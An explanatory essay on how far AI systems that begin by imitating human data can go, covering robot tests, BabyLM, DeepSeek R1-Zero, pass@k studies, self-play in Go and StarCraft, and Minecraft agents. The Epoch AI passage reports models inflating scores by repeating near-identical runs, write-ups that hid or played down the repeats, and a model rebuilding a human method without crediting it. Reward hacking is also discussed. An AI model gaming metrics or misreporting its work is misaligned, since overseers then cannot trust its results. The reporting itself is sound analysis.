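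Models sometimes recognise an object but don't use it sensibly. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on another robot test, describes a model that identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Any current language model could explain how to lift a pot, so this looks like another case of a model not applying knowledge it has. In the same test, four general models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of those systems at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

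By contrast, reinforcement learning can teach walking without any help from text. *nanoG1*, one developer's project, trained a small network to make a simulated G1 robot walk in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, with no demonstrations. A simulator can run far faster than real time, and a robot can fall over in it without getting hurt. A newborn zebra has neither advantage, and Karpathy is surely right that it couldn't learn to run by trial and error within an hour. The cold-start problem is also much milder for walking than for office work, because the reward depends on how closely the robot follows a requested speed, so even a clumsy attempt provides some signal.

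Engineers often teach robots manual skills through another kind of imitation. A person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings, as the designer of a robot test explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, this method was enough for inserting keys and spreading peanut butter, which the designer had expected to require a sense of touch.

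Text-trained models can also use skills that other systems have learned. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of OpenAI's Astra a library of ready-made skills for a real G1 robot, such as walking somewhere, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered up coffee bags and threw away cartons that had gone bad, with no further training. The language model interpreted the request and made a plan, which the robot carried out using movements from the library.

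None of these tests isolates what pretraining adds. To isolate it, researchers would have to train two robot controllers on the same demonstrations, one starting from a pretrained model and the other from random weights, and compare how many demonstrations each needed. The results above would fit a large advantage for the pretrained controller on unfamiliar objects and instructions, but not on balance or grip.

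### A child's share of words

Children learn language from far fewer words than text-trained models do, even though language is the ability that text should teach best. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) estimates that an English learner hears fewer than 100 million words from infancy to maturity, while the largest models train on more than 10 trillion, over 100,000 times as many.

This ratio of 100,000 is a poor measure of what evolution contributes. Models also learn tax law, chemistry and many languages, which no child does. Children get much more than words, since they can see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. The induction heads that help models learn from context can also form in a model trained on only as many words as a child hears.

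The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, offers a fairer comparison because it limits the data. Entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods, but also hope researchers can learn more about people from models trained on a realistic amount of data. If a network that starts from random weights can learn English grammar from so little text, children may not need much inborn knowledge of grammar either.

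The competition still lets models go through the text ten times and use unlimited computing, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In 2025, the best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. It also changed which words it hid as training went on. This probably helps because the model can hide different words each time it returns to a sentence, and so get more practice from the same text. Children mostly hear a sentence once, in order, so the winning method is not a good model of how they learn. The organisers rank systems separately on how closely they resemble people.

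*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for the 2026 competition, covering English, Dutch and Chinese. This makes the competition more relevant to evolution, because any inborn help with learning language would have to work for all three.

### Are the gaps closing?

Models seem to learn an evolved ability well from text when people often describe its results, as they do with goals and tools. They do well on tasks about intentions and tool use, and on games that need only simple ideas about objects. Text contains much less of the detail in a scene, such as exactly where each mug is, because descriptions leave most of it out. It contains almost nothing about how to balance or how hard to grip, which people know without being able to explain.

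The visual gap is closing quickly. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5.1 consistently solved 31% of the visual families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, solved 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 90%. These gains show that the weakness isn't a fixed limit of models that begin with text. They are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that size did little for early abilities, because developers change much more than size between versions.

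Robot control is improving quickly too, though from a lower level. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many robot tests, now ranks two language models above every system designed specifically for robots. On five tests it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from a quarter to 43% within three months. But on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

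Playground also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding ability or general intelligence would predict. It suspects that their developers have been training them specifically for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If so, text gave these models a starting point, and their developers are now adding the motor skills that the models couldn't learn from text.

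## How far can reinforcement learning go from an imitated starting point?

This question is easier to study in mathematics than in robotics, where skill can come from text, human demonstrations, simulators or ready-made movement software. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, and developers can apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model and see what changes.

### Reward without worked solutions

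The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model to make R1-Zero. Developers usually trained a base model on worked solutions before using any reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company's researchers skipped this step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and used a short template to instruct it to give its reasoning before its answer.

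At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. It checked correctness by comparing the final result with a known one or, for code, by running tests. Training then favoured the answers that scored above the average of their group of 16. The reasoning itself could take any form. The researchers decided against using a second neural network as a judge because they had seen long training runs produce answers that scored higher with such a judge without being any better, a problem known as reward hacking.

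Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its results and try alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning.

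The training questions came without worked solutions, but pretraining had already exposed the base model to a great deal of human reasoning. Its initial success rate of 15.6% was high enough to avoid a cold start. If each attempt at a question has a 15.6% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time, so training nearly always has a correct answer to reinforce.

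The rewards also contained little information. The whole run involved about 5.3 million attempts, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so the scores totaled less than 0.7 megabytes, about as much as the text of a long novel. They can't have taught the model many facts, and more likely selected among ways of using what it already knew.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and later added a reward for sticking to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which gives a little support to the researchers' suspicion that making a model reason in a human way makes it perform worse.

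### Habits that reward can strengthen

Some base models gain much less from reward than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

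The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training with rewards began, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Qwen's score began to climb quickly around step 30 of training, as checking and backtracking became more common.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" Llama by briefly training it on Countdown solutions that used them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or beat Qwen, provided that the examples included backtracking. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30% to 35%, so the benefit didn't come just from having more room to write. The priming worked equally well when every example reached a wrong answer.

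When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. This is expected, because the policy gradient can strengthen only what the model already does in some successful attempts.

The result with wrong answers also bears on whether pretraining supplies knowledge or a way of learning. Llama lacked a way of working, which it could learn from solutions whose content was false. It also improved as much as Qwen when the researchers continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen to contain more of these habits. Making the model larger was less reliable, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights showed more of most of the habits but still rarely backtracked.

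These results come from one game and two small models. The priming examples also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had learned from human text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could develop the habits without any human source.

### New abilities or better odds?

An average score can't show whether reward has taught a model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

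pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 1%, but a pass@128 of 72%. Suppose that a test has two problems, and that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one and slightly worse at the other:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

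The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer. But the base model can solve both problems with enough attempts, and the trained model can solve only one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. As training continued, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

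Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, a base model solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and it produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. In programming, a solution has to pass a series of tests, which is almost impossible by guessing. The base models also already had a reasonable chance of producing the solutions that the trained models gave. The researchers concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

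The same study also tested distillation, in which a model learns to copy solutions written by a stronger one, and found that it did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Distillation is imitation learning, so in this comparison imitation added abilities, while reward only made existing ones more reliable. This is nearly the opposite of the view that imitation limits what a model can do and experience extends that limit. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it can't explain how the best model gets better.

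One reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against the upper bound, and proposes that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

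These studies are all limited because nobody knows exactly what the base models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own small models from scratch. (Xiang Yue, the Yue named here, did not work on the earlier study.) They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo, so they could control how many operations each problem needed. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of a chosen difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

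On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

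In another experiment, the reinforcement learning included problems set in a context that was rare or absent in pretraining. When that context made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to it. When it made up 1%, or 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that context, although the pretraining examples from it had needed only two.

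The researchers also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but on material close to the later tasks. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

These models had only 100 million weights and did nothing but arithmetic, so the 1% threshold is unlikely to apply elsewhere. But the experiment explains the conflicting results well. Reinforcement learning adds little where pretraining has already covered a subject, and it can't improve the model on problems where it never succeeds. Between these extremes, it can extend what the model does, and the model may then be able to solve problems that were previously too hard for it. Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment fits this account, since their small model learned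 to find paths through a hard map after practising on easier ones.

A chain of 20 familiar operations can be a new ability in the same sense that a mathematical proof can be a discovery. Each step in a proof is valid by known rules, but we still call the proof a discovery if nobody had found it before. In another sense the ability isn't new, because the model already knew every operation.

### How an imitator can beat its sources

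A model that predicts beginners' chess moves plays like a beginner if it copies their mixture of moves, but it can play better by always choosing the most likely move. Suppose half of all beginners find the right move in some position, and the other half split evenly between five mistakes. Each mistake then has a probability of only 10%, so the most likely move is the right one. This works like a vote, which the right move wins because the beginners who get it wrong make different mistakes.

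Developers control this with a setting called temperature (τ). They raise every probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to one. At τ = 1, the model imitates the players' actual mixture of moves. At τ = 0.5, the chance of the right move rises from 50% to 83%, and when τ is close to zero, the model almost always chooses that move.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess games from Lichess to test whether an imitator can outperform the players it learns from. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the written record of a game, without showing them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and another only those by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. The researchers also proved that, under simplified assumptions, an imitator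 that keeps the original mixture of its sources' moves can't do better than its best source.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably ones where a typical player would blunder. A third model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its games were less varied, so voting had fewer individual errors to remove. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way.

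Voting also fails when the most common choice is a mistake. If 50% of players choose a tempting blunder and only 10% see the right move, a low temperature makes the model blunder every time. Reinforcement learning can do better because it strengthens the winning move, even if that move is rare. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results show that errors were removed, but give no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

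They also proved a version of the result for experts who are each good at different things. This version may matter more for language models, since no single person knows everything that the chemists, lawyers and programmers who wrote the pretraining text know together. The limit of imitation is therefore well above the average writer's ability, and above any writer's breadth of knowledge. In 2024 it was still an open question whether a model that began with imitation could discover something entirely new.

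### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026, models had advanced far enough to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly well-known problem solved by a language model. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is on the short list of prestigious questions called the Millennium problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

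Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that it had passed several checking programs. Forecasters with strong records had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

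These models' successes extend beyond a few famous problems. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced something worth publishing for roughly one problem in eleven. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

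The companies have published little about how they trained these systems. They are language models, so they almost certainly began by predicting human text, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, its released model, with both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nobody has published how well the corresponding base models do on the same problems with the same amount of computing. The results show that a model that starts by imitating people can go beyond them, but without that comparison they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

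Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Checking a proof in Lean is reliable and takes little compute compared with finding one, so a developer can reward a model for solving problems that no person has solved. A checker also makes rare successes useful. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, it has a 95% chance of finding one within 3,000 attempts, and the checker will identify it. In a subject without a checker, the same model would produce about three right answers among nearly 3,000 wrong ones, and nobody could easily tell which were right.

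In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton distinguished mathematics, which he called "more like standard planning", from learning about the physical world. He can therefore accept the results of 2026 without giving up his main claim, and the distinction isn't an excuse, because he made it before those results.

Besides planning, a system needs a sense of which steps are worth trying, because the rules of logic allow an enormous number of them at every point in a proof. The history of mathematics recorded in text is an obvious source for that sense. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new kind of mathematics or an undiscovered link between separate areas. It is still unclear whether this proof contains either, because it is so long and rough that mathematicians have only begun to work through it.

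### Research without an answer key

Models do much worse at inventing new methods in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to develop a training technique that matched a recent human one. Neither model had seen the human paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed the human technique to get more out of failed attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that crashes earns no reward, even though the computer also produces an error message showing what went wrong. Their method adds such feedback to the model's context, so that the model can make better predictions, and then trains the model to make those predictions without the feedback. This way, a failed attempt can provide corrections for many individual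 tokens.

On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and the model had inflated its score by repeating nearly identical runs. After Epoch AI corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, and the full report (Owen, 2026) puts its share at 2%.

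Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Fable 5 described some of its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had relied on.

Newer models had probably seen the human paper in pretraining, but they failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Even with the right idea, the models had trouble making it work.

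This test had a numerical score, but unlike a proof check in mathematics, the score was noisy and each attempt took a lot of computing. Repeating a training run can raise its best score by luck, whereas Lean rejects the same faulty proof every time. A model that can run only a limited number of experiments also can't rely on rare successes, so it needs good judgement about which experiment to run next. A system might learn that judgement from reward, but for the same computing it would get far fewer rewarded attempts than R1-Zero did with its 5.3 million short problems.

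The comparison is also somewhat harsh on the models, because Epoch AI chose a human paper that had succeeded, and most research projects don't produce an improvement of that size. It covered only one task. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about skills relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on tests at the evaluation organisation METR.

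A different kind of test points to the same weakness, though. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two high-quality papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' summary, says the agents currently lack creativity and judgement, and suggests that more targeted training might overcome this.

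When no program can check the quality of a model's output, developers can train a second network to predict what people would prefer. DeepSeek did this to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, but used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer training risked reward hacking. Research taste would probably be at least as hard to score as helpfulness. So how far reinforcement learning can go may now depend less on the imitated starting point than on the supply of rewards that are accurate, easy to produce and hard to exploit.

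### Models that stop in 1930

It is often hard to tell whether a model discovered something or found it in its training text. Training a model only on text that predates a discovery would help, because researchers could then see whether the model makes the discovery by itself. This test would also extend the question to physics and biology, where Sutton thinks a system has to learn from observation.

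Several language models have been trained on historical text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Asking modern models to write as if it were 1914 worked poorly. Up to 20% of some models' answers contained giveaway remarks, such as that something was "not yet known" in 1914. Talkie, one of the largest historical models, has 13 billion weights. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals.

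To keep later knowledge out of the training text, Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to transcribe scanned pages, because such systems sometimes insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show that a model has learned its history, while correct answers about later events suggest a leak. Researchers need both results because a model that can't recall the earlier events might also miss the later ones, even if there was a leak.

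Researchers have mostly used these models to study forecasting, how well models generalise over time, and how people in the past thought. Nobody seems to have shown convincingly that such a model can rediscover a major scientific result. A failure wouldn't mean much yet, because Talkie was trained on less than 2% as much text as Llama 3, and it is still unclear how well historical models can reason compared with modern ones.

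Applying reinforcement learning to a historical model would give later knowledge another way to leak in. Astronomers in 1900 knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but they couldn't know that this puzzle, out of the many they faced, would turn out to support a new theory of gravity. A researcher who rewards the model for working on Mercury has already given it part of the answer. A fairer test would use many puzzles from the period, including some that later proved to be measurement errors, and leave the model to identify which ones required a new theory.

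## Does the bitter lesson rule out starting from human data?

Models that began by imitating people have later solved problems that no person had solved. But Sutton expects systems that learn only from experience to overtake those that began with human knowledge, as he thinks has happened repeatedly in the history of AI.

### What the essay claims

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation eventually work best, by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing can improve a system mainly by adding human knowledge. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computing becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

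Sutton gives four examples. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Each time, human knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and a breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

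The losing methods in these examples used knowledge that researchers had built in by hand, whereas the winning methods in speech and vision learned from human data. Speech recognisers learned from recordings of people talking, and vision networks learned from photographs that people had taken and labelled. Sutton gives part of the credit for modern speech recognition to "learning on huge training sets".

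Pretraining seems to do well by this standard, since nobody writes rules of grammar into a language model. But Sutton ends his essay by asking for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a large collection of text is mostly a record of what people have already discovered or thought. The essay doesn't discuss language models, and both sides can find support in it.

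### Useless, overtaken or a trap

People who cite the bitter lesson against human data may mean that such data is useless, that it helps now but will be overtaken, or that researchers who start with it get stuck. Sutton doesn't think it is useless, since he wrote in 2019 that building in knowledge always helps in the short term.

In 2025, Patel asked Sutton why language models couldn't be the base on which systems learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge never "has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach, and then others with more scalable methods beat them. Later in the interview he described the bitter lesson as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

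So the lesson can't rule out anything in principle. How much weight it deserves depends on how reliable the pattern is, and the best evidence comes from problems that researchers have tried to solve both with and without human data, such as Go, StarCraft II and Minecraft.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go using two networks. One suggested moves, and the other, called a value function, estimated who would win from a given position. The first network learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play, which is reinforcement learning against copies of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

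The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and never saw a human game. Before each move, it explored 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position was

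loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, π is the probability the search gave to each move, and p is the probability the network gave it. The second term has the same form as the pretraining loss. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by imitation, but it imitated a stronger version of itself, and its examples improved whenever the network did, while a collection of human games stays the same.

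Self-play also avoids the cold-start problem in Go. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce one success and one failure. Evenly matched players each win about half the time, the rate at which right-or-wrong rewards can give the largest learning signal. The search then adds a correction for every move to the single result of each game.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0, running on four specialised chips while its opponent used 48. But we can learn little about human data from this score, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two improvements in the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

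AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network design, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858, a gap of 327 points, compared with 1,446 between AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee. We can't tell how much of the 327-point gap came from the human games and how much from the handcrafted features. Master had also beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had not kept it near human level.

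Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict experts' moves. It chose the expert's move 60.4% of the time on one set of games, and it predicted experts better than AlphaGo Zero did. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Predicting people accurately again did not produce the best policy. But this network had no self-play, so the result only counts against training by imitation alone. A language model that is later trained with reinforcement learning is more like Master.

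The search formula suggests how a human start could hold a program back. When choosing which move to explore next, the search adds a bonus to each move's estimated value:

bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability that the network assigns to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose two moves look equally good, but the network assigns 10% to one and 0.1% to the other. The search will visit the first about a hundred times before it tries the second. A network trained on human games may therefore steer the search away from good moves that people rarely play.

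This bias should fade with enough self-play. The program adds random noise to the probabilities so that it can try any move, and if an unlikely move does well, the search visits it more often and training makes it more probable. Starting from scratch still changes what a program learns and when. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals hadn't known, but it was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human players learn early.

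DeepMind next made the method more general. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with a single architecture. AlphaZero played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, even though it no longer used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important. Removing this built-in knowledge did no harm, as Sutton would expect.

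AlphaZero also needed much less search than conventional chess programs. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined 80,000 positions per second, while the leading program, Stockfish, examined 70 million. Knowing which positions are promising is evidently still very valuable in chess, but AlphaZero learned this through self-play instead of from people.

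### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and control hundreds of units in real time, while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against many versions of itself, it was better than 99.8%.

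The researchers used human games because they doubted that an agent could discover good strategies by chance. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft. To find out that aircraft are useful, it has to build them and use them skilfully, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

They tested this by changing how the agent used human data:

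| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| As above, with rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

A player that never acts is rated 0, and the easiest opponent built into the game is rated 418. The agent without human data was therefore far worse than an opponent meant for beginners. These tests used one map, one pairing of armies and 10 billion steps of training, so they don't show what an agent could learn from scratch with much more computing power.

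Starting from imitation was not enough either. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the imitator, and also penalising it for departing from human play added another 380. Human games kept the StarCraft agent exploring sensible strategies throughout training, whereas in Go they gave a program a head start that it could later do without.

### Minecraft

Minecraft players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground.

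In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to learn from online videos of people playing a video game. The videos show the screen but not which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while a program recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from what happened before and after it. This network then labelled 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and another network learned to imitate the players from the labelled video.

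The imitator played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the people the researchers had hired. But it could learn when Baker and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, with a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A network that started with random weights earned almost no reward from the same training and never learned to collect logs reliably. Cutting a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks half the time at random succeeds about once in 2⁶⁰ (a billion billion) tries.

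Starting from the imitator, reinforcement learning got as far as making furnaces. When the imitator was first trained further on videos of the early game, the resulting agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal managed 15% and 12%. As in StarCraft, the agent needed a penalty for departing from the imitated policy. Without one, it seems to have forgotten later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while still learning to chop wood.

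Starting from human data doesn't protect an agent from a badly designed reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent trained this way that could not learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. The researchers suspected that it was failing to actually craft the items.

A later system, DreamerV3, got diamonds without human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a version of which *Nature* published in 2025. One of DreamerV3's networks learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. A second network is the value function, and a third chooses actions and practises on short sequences that the world model generates. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond. Training each one took a single graphics processor nine days, whereas Baker and colleagues had used 720 for about nine days just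 to train their imitator.

But the two systems played under very different conditions:

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play it learned from | 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Controls | Ordinary mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with ready-made crafting commands |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Experience during reinforcement learning | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
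| Games with a diamond by the end of training | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

The simpler controls probably made a large difference. Hafner and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, from random weights. It scored 5.1 in a version of the task that gave one point for each of 12 milestones. A random start had earned almost nothing with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. A researcher can therefore overcome a cold start by improving the policy or by making the task easier to progress through by chance.

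DreamerV3 also received more human help than "without human data" suggests. It earned rewards for 12 milestones, starting with a log and ending with a diamond, which guided it through the items it needed along the way. Video PreTraining had similar help. Writing such a list requires knowing the route to the goal, which nobody knows for an unsolved scientific problem.

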